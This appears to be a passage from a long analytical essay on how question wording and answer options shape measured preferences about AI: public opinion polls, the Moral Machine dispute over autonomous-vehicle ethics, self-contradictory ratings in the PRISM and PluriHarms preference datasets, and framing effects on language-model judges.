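The first two questions are not equivalent, since one is about society over 20 years and the other is about the country over ten. But both included the answer that AI would be equally positive and negative, and the results are almost the same. Far fewer people took neither side in the Quinnipiac poll. Twice as many were positive as in the Annenberg poll, taken at about the same time, but more were negative too, so the gap narrowed only from 25 points to 21. This suggests that people who choose a middle answer would split fairly evenly if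 they had to take a side. The Pew figures come from Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026).

The gap was much larger in Pew's June poll, likely because Pew asked about feelings. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be more worried than excited. A middle answer cannot explain the difference, because Pew and Annenberg both offered one that summer and similar shares of people chose it (37% and 35%). The gap was still 43 points in the Pew poll and 21 in the Annenberg poll.

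Pew has also changed the wording of its question. The 2021 version began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". That year, about twice as many people were more concerned than excited as were more excited than concerned. By 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Pew reports the results as a single trend. Opinion has probably become more negative, but without a split ballot nobody can tell how much of the change comes from the new wording.

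Pollsters sometimes assign people at random for reasons other than testing a wording. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) divided people at random between two forms that differed in which chatbots they asked about. One included Claude and Copilot, for example, and the other Gemini and Grok. Both forms had the same questions about AI's impact, with the order of the answers reversed for some people. The differences in the table come from separate surveys, so dates and samples may account for part of them.

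Reactions are also more negative than positive in questions about particular uses of AI. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a poll about seven situations in which people might learn that AI had been involved in something, such as a painting or a news article. The pattern held for all seven, though many people expressed no opinion in either direction.

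### What people picture when they read "AI"

Two people can read the same survey question and have different things in mind when they answer. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans what type of AI came to mind first, the most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction and 7% mentioned images and videos (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*).

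In October 2025, for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 Americans whether they agreed with a statement from an Ipsos poll that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

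The two groups reached opposite conclusions, but this was not an experiment. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to think about society, and because the interviewer asked about this afterwards, some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. Hall and colleagues showed that people can easily do this. The original Ipsos poll, also from 2025, found a different level of support, with 42% seeing more benefits and 41% not. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap. Roser shows how much recruitment can matter with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. One in five Americans under 30 agreed with it in an opt-in poll, compared with 3% on Pew's randomly recruited panel.

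A randomised test could tell some people to consider their own lives and others to consider society. Pew's February questionnaire asked everyone about both in separate questions, so it is at least clear which one each answer refers to. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, answers depended heavily on the subject. For medical research, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact and 16% a negative one, while for personal privacy the figures were 6% and 69%. A respondent who has just read about a new drug may well answer a general question about AI differently from one who has just read about a data leak.

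In the surveys that Roser compared, the direction of opinion about AI's effect on society has so far stayed the same across different wordings. The Ipsos statement about products and services produced a near tie, but it covers a narrower topic and its format encourages agreement. The share of Americans with a positive view varied widely, from 9% to 34% in 2026. A change of wording is most likely to change which side leads when results are close. In the Annenberg data, 24% expected AI to make government services more effective and 31% expected the opposite, a difference that a modest wording effect could reverse. On regulation, 68% thought the government had done too little and 8% thought it had done too much. An effect as large as Rugg's could bring the first group below half, but it would still be larger than the second.

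## The Moral Machine and the dispute over how it asked

Judgments about what a machine should do in a particular situation bring an engineer closer to a rule to program than the finding that more Americans are concerned about AI than excited. The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, collected such judgments by asking visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Two psychologists later asked people similar questions with one extra answer, which was the most common choice on most questions.

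### How choices became weights

In each accident, a car's brakes have failed, and one group dies if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20 that included babies, doctors, homeless people and pets. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 accidents in a row. Awad and colleagues varied nine features: species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. This gave about 26 million possible accidents.

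The researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for separating the influence of several features that vary at once, to measure how much each feature counted. Suppose every accident puts a child against an elderly person, only one of whom is crossing legally. In half the accidents the child is crossing legally, and 90% of visitors spare the child. In the other half the elderly person is crossing legally, and 60% spare the child. Overall, visitors spare the child 75% of the time and the elderly person 25%, so the effect of age is 0.50. They spare the person crossing legally 90% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second. That averages 65%, compared with 35% for the person crossing illegally, so the effect of legality is 0.30. The researchers can therefore conclude that age counts for more than legality without asking visitors to rank the two.

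In the real data, the effect of age was 0.49, meaning visitors spared the young about three times in four. Visitors also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for saving women, the fit and people of high status, and even weaker ones for saving pedestrians and for not swerving.

These effects measure how often a feature tips a choice, not how much people care about it. If one person picks the woman because they believe women's lives matter more, and another thinks sex is irrelevant but picks her because they have to pick somebody, the Moral Machine records the same answer for both.

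The visitors had selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. Still, among the nearly 493,000 visitors who gave their age, education, sex, income, politics and religious views, none of these characteristics split people into groups with opposite preferences. Countries differed more in how strong the preferences were. Visitors from more economically unequal countries, for example, favoured high-status characters more.

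A German government commission had proposed in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues pointed out that this clashes with the public's preference for saving children. They predicted a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but did not argue that governments must follow the public.

### Adding an equal option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the website could not have detected a wish for equal treatment, because every answer saved one group at the expense of another. For their first study, in April 2019, they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. After exclusions, 2,352 remained. They replaced the complicated accidents with eight plain questions, one for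 each feature except species. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to choose between two answers, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

When the only options were to save women or men, 87.7% of respondents chose women, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when that was offered as a third answer. The equal option was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer, which was one of eight.

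Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed at least one of three attention checks, as they had announced in advance. One check asked whether equal treatment had been among the answers, so it was likely to exclude people who had been offered that option but overlooked it. This may have raised the figures for equality, but it cannot explain them. Even if all 647 had been offered equal treatment and had chosen to save one sex over the other, 64% would still have chosen equal treatment.

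The two results are compatible. A person who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third will save women when given two options and choose equal treatment when given three. The ranking stays the same, so this is neither a preference reversal nor a framing effect. The forced choice shows people's second preference, which would matter if cars had to take sex into account. But as Bigman and Gray observe, a car can ignore a pedestrian's sex or never detect it, which also suits current technology better.

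They add that if the website had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

In another of their studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This supports the general argument, but it does not show how people feel about age alone. Someone who wants cars to spare children but is appalled by sparing the rich would have had to accept or reject both policies together, and might well have rejected them.

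### Where the word "kill" went

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, accept that visitors could not say outright that a feature should not count and could only show this through their choices. Every accident varied at least two features, so a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could decide by something else, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been zero. The arithmetic is right. In the two-feature example, a visitor who always spares the person crossing legally spares the child exactly half the time. But visitors would have had to think of this strategy themselves and keep to it through 13 accidents.

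They object mainly to the wording of the third answer. The first two answers state that the car will "kill" someone, while the third mentions only equal treatment. They suggest that the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which is equally valid but sounds much worse.

Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this objection. In their second study, they offered 843 Americans a different third answer, that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on lawfulness, 53.1% wanted to spare people who obeyed the law. In the first study, the most common answer to that question had been equal treatment, so the majority's preference seems to have reversed.

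Awad and colleagues found that, on half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study than in the first. For age, it fell from 77.3% to 61.1%. They attribute the fall to the blunter wording, which is plausible, but the participants also differed. The first study used the matched American and British samples, while the second recruited Americans with an average age of 35 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants were not randomly assigned to a wording, so the fall is an uncertain estimate of the wording's effect.

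The dispute therefore involves two effects. Adding the equal option changed what people could choose, and this greatly changed the results on the question about men and women. Rewording the option changed only how it sounded, as in the disease problem, if both versions describe the same policy. On the question about men and women, the rewording lowered support for the option by five points but left a huge majority in favor. It could change the result only where opinion was closer, as it was on lawfulness. To measure both effects properly, researchers could randomly divide one sample into four groups, which neither team reported doing. One group would have no equal option, and the other three would see it described as treating lives equally, ignoring personal features or killing indiscriminately.

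### What visitors did with the sliders

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine website. After making their 13 decisions, visitors could agree to help explain them and were then shown a page with nine sliders. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and leaving it in the middle meant that age should not count. No text described the middle, so no appealing or off-putting wording could sway visitors toward or away from it.

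The results cover 585,531 people. On four features with strong effects in the accidents (species, number of lives, age and lawfulness), most answers leaned the same way as before, and equality was not the most common position. On four features with weak effects (sex, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving), equality was the most common position. Social status was the exception, because visitors had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but most often treated high and low status equally on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the accident choices revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

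The sliders also have a weakness, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, not in the middle. Someone whose choices had favoured children therefore found the slider already on the children's side. In the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, an arbitrary first number pulled later answers towards it, and a starting position presented as a description of the visitor may have a stronger pull. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one slider, but only 190,862 people moved the least-used one. For each slider, Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who had moved it and found the same pattern. This rules out untouched sliders as the explanation, but not sliders that were moved only a little from a misleading start.

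The slider results are also closer to Bigman and Gray's than the tone of the exchange suggests. Under both methods, people wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. Slider responses favoured people crossing legally, as did the majority in Bigman and Gray's second study. The clearest remaining disagreement is about age, and it may partly reflect the answer format. A person who leans slightly towards saving children can move a slider slightly. With three answers, the same person must choose between equal treatment and a policy of always killing the elderly person, and may well prefer equality.

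### What a car does when it treats people equally

The instruction to "treat equally" does not determine where a car should steer. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (the psychologist who had criticised the website) propose that people want impartiality. They define this, following the philosopher Bernard Gert, as keeping certain considerations out of a decision. Because impartiality only rules considerations out, the car still needs a second rule to decide where to steer, and several very different ones would qualify.

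Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. If it chooses at random, each has an even chance of dying. If its rule is to stay on course, the woman dies. That rule is impartial, since her sex played no part. But it gave her no chance of surviving, so many people would hesitate to call it equal treatment. Now suppose the car will kill a mother and child if it stays on course, but can swerve one way and kill only the mother, or the other way and kill only the child. A random choice among the three paths would kill both a third of the time. A sensible rule would first exclude the path that kills both, then choose at random between the other two.

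In November 2023, Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about three pairs of victims: a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each participant saw every pair three times, each time with a different impartial option: the car would stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The option to alternate between the doctor and the homeless person stated that each would be killed, so it lacked the advantage that Awad and colleagues had complained about.

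Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time. It was most popular when it meant staying on course (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). Other researchers had found that people prefer that cars choose victims at random rather than by group. Paulo and colleagues think people were drawn to the impartiality rather than to randomness itself, and the greater popularity of staying on course fits that reading.

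The table compares the impartial answers about sex and age. The first two rows come from Bigman and Gray's studies, and the last is an average over the three rules.

| Impartial option | Participants | Ignore sex | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | 1,223 | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature | 843 | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 102 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

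Fewer people choose equal treatment as the option becomes more concrete. The decline is small on sex, but on age it reverses the majority, and 58.8% of participants in the last study would save the child. Paulo and colleagues suggest the different wording as a possible reason. The three options describe different policies, however, because a person can favour equal treatment in general and dislike a car that alternates between killing children and the elderly. The last sample is also small, and participants saw all the versions together with a note that the options were not identical, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. Even so, the 77.3% who wanted children and elderly people treated equally cannot count as support for any particular way of treating them equally.

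### Turning the answers into a rule

Noothigattu and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million comparisons made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website to build an automated voting system. As *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) explains, a car with such a system would list the features of each outcome, multiply each feature by the average weight the public gives it, add up the results and choose the outcome with the highest total.

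This procedure turns weak preferences into absolute rules. With the effects from the two-feature example as weights, a child crossing illegally scores 0.50 and an elderly person crossing legally scores 0.30. The car would spare the child every time, although 40% of visitors would have spared the elderly person. When two outcomes differ only in the victims' sex, any weight above zero determines whom the car spares. If most people would save the woman when forced to choose, the car could always kill the man, even if nearly all of them wanted it to ignore sex.

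The Bradley-Terry formula for reward models has the same problem. If 87.7% of people choose to save the woman, the best fit scores that outcome about 1.96 higher than saving the man. If an answer of "equally" counts as half a vote for each, the scores for the group offered three answers are within about 0.04 of each other. The formula can represent indifference, but only if respondents can express it in their answers.

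The forced choices have also become a standard for testing language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judged up to 10,000 such accidents. The researchers calculated each model's nine effects and measured their distance from the human ones. On this measure, a model that ignores status is further from human preferences than one that favours high-status victims as much as the website's visitors did. Yet when those visitors used sliders, they most often chose to give status no weight.

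Models' answers, too, can depend on the available options. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compare the value of lives in different countries. It ranked some countries' lives above others' on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar effect in 24 models. When asked for their stated preferences and allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends", the models gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

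*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that using such data as a benchmark treats survey answers as a stand-in for moral facts. A better questionnaire, even one with a perfectly worded third option, would not resolve this objection.

The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles prohibited any weighting of people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, even though the dispute was unresolved. The ban agrees with most of the evidence on sex and status, but it overrides whatever preference the public has for saving children. It leaves open whether a car that cannot save everyone should stay on course or choose at random. The public could still help decide that if those asked are told who would die under each rule.

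## Preference datasets in which raters contradict themselves

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually collect each rating once, so they cannot tell whether the rater would give the same score again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for datasets in which the same person had scored two nearly identical items, and used PRISM and PluriHarms. They argue that many of the ratings in these datasets do not express preferences. Both datasets contain striking contradictions, though fewer than the published percentages imply.

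*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants typed an opening message on any subject, read answers from up to four models and scored each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving participants two answers to choose between at each turn.

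In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer them helpfully and accurately. To produce the prompts, they had a language model turn each of 5,692 existing prompts into 11 versions that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. They kept at most two versions of any original. Two similar prompts in PluriHarms may therefore be versions of the same original that the model wrote to differ in harmfulness.

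### How many pairs were really equivalent

Ghafouri and colleagues matched prompts with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They accepted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no prompt appeared twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by 15 or more points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

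The 15-point threshold was chosen because it was about one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets. A threshold set this way will always catch a fair number of pairs, however small the differences are overall. If the differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation in either direction. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of whether these raters were unusually erratic.

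The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and, in each of the other four, judged one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 106 cases, a rater scored the more harmful prompt in one of these four pairs more than 15 points higher. An appendix counts these cases as consistent, but they still make up 44% of the 240 "inconsistent" ones, because any difference above 15 points is included in that total.

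A stricter and more informative count in the same work includes 47 cases in which a rater scored equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart, and 31 in which a rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. Together these make up 11.6% of the observations. The table shows the three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues treated as equivalent.

| Subject | First prompt | Second prompt | Average scores | Raters over 30 points apart |
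|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Override boron controls to raise reactivity, ignoring alarms | Maximise power by changing boron levels, suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Software security | How a researcher would find an app's weaknesses without exploiting them | Detailed steps for someone studying how to test an app's security | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Goldman Sachs | Degrees that senior executives commonly hold | The chief executive's college and subject | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

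One rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0, which is hard to justify on any view of reactor safety. But the prompts are not logically equivalent. Ignoring an alarm and disabling a shutdown system are different acts, and maximising power could be read as an engineer's ordinary goal. In the security pair, only the first prompt rules out exploiting the weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar reassurance in a prompt about self-injury as a reason for a lower score. The two Goldman Sachs prompts ask for different facts.

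The averages help to separate random error from an effect of wording. On the security pair, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, but the average moved by only 1.1 because the changes almost cancelled out. On the reactor pair, the average fell by 14.9 points, as expected if the wording pushed raters in one direction, though it stayed above the midpoint of the scale. PluriHarms' evidence for a systematic effect of wording therefore comes from one pair of prompts, which differ in more than wording.

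Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which 15 people scored two pairs of reworded prompts for harm. The average score shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because two people would have had to move almost the whole length of the scale to shift the averages that far. A larger survey would be needed to show how common such shifts are.

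### "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100

PRISM allows a cleaner test because some raters scored exactly the same text more than once. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 65 had identical prompts and answers. In the rest, the texts differed, perhaps only slightly, and scoring two different answers differently is not a contradiction.

A second figure for PRISM looks much worse. An appendix reports inconsistency in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and according to the main text, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. The larger pool probably consists mostly of competing answers to the same prompt, and the dataset was built to record which of those answers people preferred. Participants saw up to four answers to each of their 8,011 opening messages, which would give as many as 48,066 such pairs.

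Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 65 pairs to 44 in which the same model had produced both answers. They sorted these into four categories by the possible cause of the contradiction.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
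| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a remark about leaders of insurrections | 63 and 85 |

They recommend a different treatment for each category. Developers should exclude or give less weight to non-attitudes, the kind of answer Converse suspected in his interviews. Developers should ask better questions where people construct a preference, and fix the task where raters have misunderstood it. Only genuine preferences should be used for training unchanged.

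The categories are useful, but the counts depend heavily on how the researchers assigned them. They classed a contradiction as a non-attitude when they could think of no reason to prefer one score to the other, so all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into that category. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, so the sample has very little evidence about the judgments that matter most for AI rules. It also leaves out every repeated answer that raters scored consistently, so it cannot be used to estimate how common contradictions are.

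Some of these contradictions may have arisen because raters left a slider untouched. Kirk and colleagues report a spike of scores at exactly 50, the slider's starting position. A score of 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, including the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues say that raters scored the repeated items on different occasions, but after the opening message PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and these could be identical. One rater's prompt was a whole sentence thanking the model for its helpful advice, and the two identical replies received 100 and 50. That rater may have typed the same sentence on two occasions, but it seems likelier that they saw two copies of one reply and moved only one slider.

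### Are strict raters more consistent?

Contradictions matter more for training if they push ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they do, using a measure they call the inconsistency ratio. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept themes in which a rater had scored at least five prompts. For each rater and theme, they then calculated

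inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores.

A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, are no more alike than their scores for the same number of prompts picked at random. Raters with lower ratios, meaning more consistent scores, gave higher harm scores on average (correlation −0.65). The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters make harm judgments more permissive.

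But the ratio does not measure whether raters contradict themselves. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts of different severity, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals range from mild to extreme. A rater who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a variance of 800, while one who gives them all 90 has a variance of zero. The second rater looks more consistent, and also stricter, because they made no distinctions.

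The top of the scale could have a similar effect. If a rater wanted to score five prompts in a harmful theme 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, they would have to enter 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, which reduces the variance within the theme from 200 to 64. If the same rater gives harmless prompts low scores, their random sets still mix high and low scores, so the ratio falls and the rater appears more consistent. The comparison with random sets prevents this for someone who scores every prompt near 100, because their random sets vary as little as their themes. Average scores for the two prompts about gaining children's trust online were 85.9 and 79.5, so many raters must have been close to the limit. Ghafouri and colleagues report no test for this effect, such as leaving out the themes with the highest scores.

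Their best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the correct figure appears to be 11.3%. To simulate a small project, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, 17 of the 150 labels changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure appears to be the sum of the two, although a developer who removed inconsistent raters would make only the first change. Similarly, removing the less consistent half would raise the average score by about 6.6 points, which is half the gap between the groups.

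Even a change in 11.3% of labels would matter for a safety system, but removing any half of the raters would change some labels. Li and colleagues chose 64% of their prompts from the middle of the range of harm, where a few votes can decide the label. Ghafouri and colleagues do not say how many labels change when they remove a random half of the raters. They also leave open whether filtering improves the trained model. Whether a developer is entitled to discard people's answers is a separate question.

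### Noise, inattention and stable differences

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is that inconsistencies are noise, which averages out over many raters or could be accounted for by a better statistical model. They accept that some variation carries information. If someone chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference is defensible. But they reply that a single noise term cannot distinguish this person from someone with no preference, or from someone who reacts to a word that the model should ignore. They also point to the link between inconsistency and permissive ratings, since noise that leans one way does not average out. The first reply is sound, but the second depends on the inconsistency ratio, which may have produced the link by itself.

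Another objection is that the raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and scored clear cases sensibly. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had already excluded the eight participants who failed any of three checks. The rest gave average scores of 92 to three plainly harmful prompts and 7 to three plainly harmless ones, so they understood the task. They could still have lost concentration occasionally over 150 prompts, and a lapse is harder to detect on a borderline prompt.

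PluriHarms also contains evidence that raters' answers are far from arbitrary. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, one person's scores on 100 prompts and had it predict the same person's scores on the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given all raters' average scores instead. People must therefore differ from one another in ways that persist from prompt to prompt. Part of this may be that some people use higher numbers than others, but if raters were purely guessing, a person's earlier scores would not have helped the model predict the rest.

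### Scoring answers and comparing them

A rater may score one AI answer higher but choose the other, as with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on answers from an early chatbot. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, and separately picked the better of two answers or called them equal. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the scores and the direct choice gave different results.

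Many of these mismatches are not preference reversals. If someone gives two answers a 6 each and later picks the first, the comparison counts as a mismatch, but the person has only broken a tie. Such ties were probably common, since raters gave a large share of answers the top score of 7. The mismatches were concentrated in pairs that raters saw as close in quality. Raters also disagreed with one another. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit for cases where just one side said "equal".

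Some of the difference was systematic, however. Raters tended to give higher scores to answers packed with information when they scored each answer separately, but to prefer the more accurate answer when they saw two together. Side-by-side comparison may have made errors easier to notice, much as it made the number of jobs easier to judge in the experiment about two candidates.

The choice of method also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several answers from the chatbot. When people judged the results by comparison, the system trained on comparisons improved on the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. The second difference is small, but a developer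 who used the same method for training and testing would have concluded that it was the better method, whichever one they chose.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) suggests that people judging art agree more when they compare works than when they score them. Five experts judged the same paintings both by comparing pairs and by scoring them from 1 to 5, and their rankings were more alike on all four measures of agreement when they compared pairs. The test may favour comparisons, because a ranking built from many pairwise choices can separate paintings that would all receive a 4. Comparisons can show that one painting is better than another but not whether either is good, so the researchers used comparisons to set the order and the scores experts agreed on to fix the scale.

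Kirk and colleagues chose scores for PRISM because scores show how strongly people feel and can be converted into rankings, while rankings cannot be converted into scores. They acknowledge that scoring takes more effort and adds noise. Before the conversations, they also asked participants how important qualities such as safety and factual accuracy were in an AI model. After each conversation, they asked how much each quality had influenced the participant's choice of the best answer. The two sets of answers were only weakly related. People may not know what sways them, but the mismatch could also arise because a quality isn't relevant to every conversation, as when someone who cares about safety asks for a recipe.

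### The same moral choice on another day

*On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people stand by their judgments, which most datasets of AI ratings were not designed to do. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. On controversial cases, they changed their answers roughly 10% to 18% of the time. They did so more often on cases they found difficult and took longer to decide.

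Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of more than 400 participants over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answer to a repeated case about 6% to 20% of the time. Some also seemed to change how much weight they gave to features of the patients from one session to another. Simple AI models predicted people's choices less well when those choices were less stable, and the predictions worsened over time.

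These figures are much lower than the rates for PRISM's raters, but the tasks are different. A choice between two patients can only stay the same or flip, while a slider can move a long way without changing which answer the person prefers. The kidney studies also kept the wording the same, so they show how much people's answers vary when the question doesn't change. Any test of rewording needs such a baseline. If someone changes 15% of their answers between sessions, a model that had copied their first answers perfectly would get 15% of the later ones wrong, and rewording the questions could explain only changes beyond that 15%.

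### AI judges

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper and can judge many more answers. They commonly test such a model by how often it agrees with people. Bansal and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the majority of three people on 60.5% of comparisons, almost as often as a fourth person did. Its scores also conflicted with its direct choices in 59.4% of cases, nearly the same rate as for humans. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that matching human ratings means little if those ratings express no preference. The same would apply to AI agents that answer on behalf of citizens.

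Language models can also react strongly to wording. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a dilemma in which everyone alive must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A always survives, but those who choose B die unless enough other people choose B too. One wording began with the personal consequences: you will survive if you choose A, and you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of people do the same. The other described the results for the group: those who chose B will die if most people choose A, and everyone will survive if most choose B.

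Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second, a difference of 64.5 percentage points. Three Mistral models switched almost completely from never choosing B to always choosing it. The three DeepSeek models moved by only ten points, which could be chance.

The outcomes are the same in both versions, except that the second does not cover an exact tie. The second also leaves the reader to work out that people who choose A will survive. Choosing B is only worthwhile for someone who expects many others to choose it, and if everyone reads the same text, a wording that makes B sound attractive is a reason to expect more people to choose it. A model whose goal is to save as many people as possible could therefore answer the two versions differently without making a mistake. This does not apply to the disease problem,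 where the outcome doesn't depend on what others choose.

Wording seems to affect models much less when they reason before answering. In trials without visible reasoning, the share choosing B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% from one wording to the other. In trials with visible reasoning, it rose from 0.3% to 25.4%, so most answers were A under both wordings. Wang and Zhang did not assign reasoning at random, and the models that reasoned may differ in other ways. Still, results from models that answer immediately may exaggerate how much wording would affect a judge that reasons first.

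Other research has found that models' preferences are fairly stable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and estimated how much each model valued every outcome. These estimates remained highly correlated when the researchers changed the phrasing of the question, its language or the labels of the options.

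The two findings are compatible because the designs differ. Mazeika and colleagues mainly changed the question around the outcomes, while Wang and Zhang changed how the text described the consequences of each option. We can also infer little about any one choice from a correlation across hundreds of outcomes. Most pairs are far apart in value, such as a small gift and a natural disaster, and no ordinary rewording would reverse them. If two outcomes of nearly equal value swap ranks, the correlation hardly changes, but the model's decision between those two reverses. Wang and Zhang tested a single dilemma on which people can reasonably disagree. Changing the available answers can also affect the results, as it did when GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries.

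The stable rankings offer some reassurance to a developer who uses a model to sort good answers from plainly bad ones. Using an AI judge to apply one written principle to thousands of borderline answers is closer to Wang and Zhang's experiment. Human raters may interpret a principle differently, and some of their errors will cancel out. A single model is given the same wording every time, so if that wording biases its decisions, it will tend to bias thousands of them in the same direction.

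## Where wording enters public processes for setting AI rules

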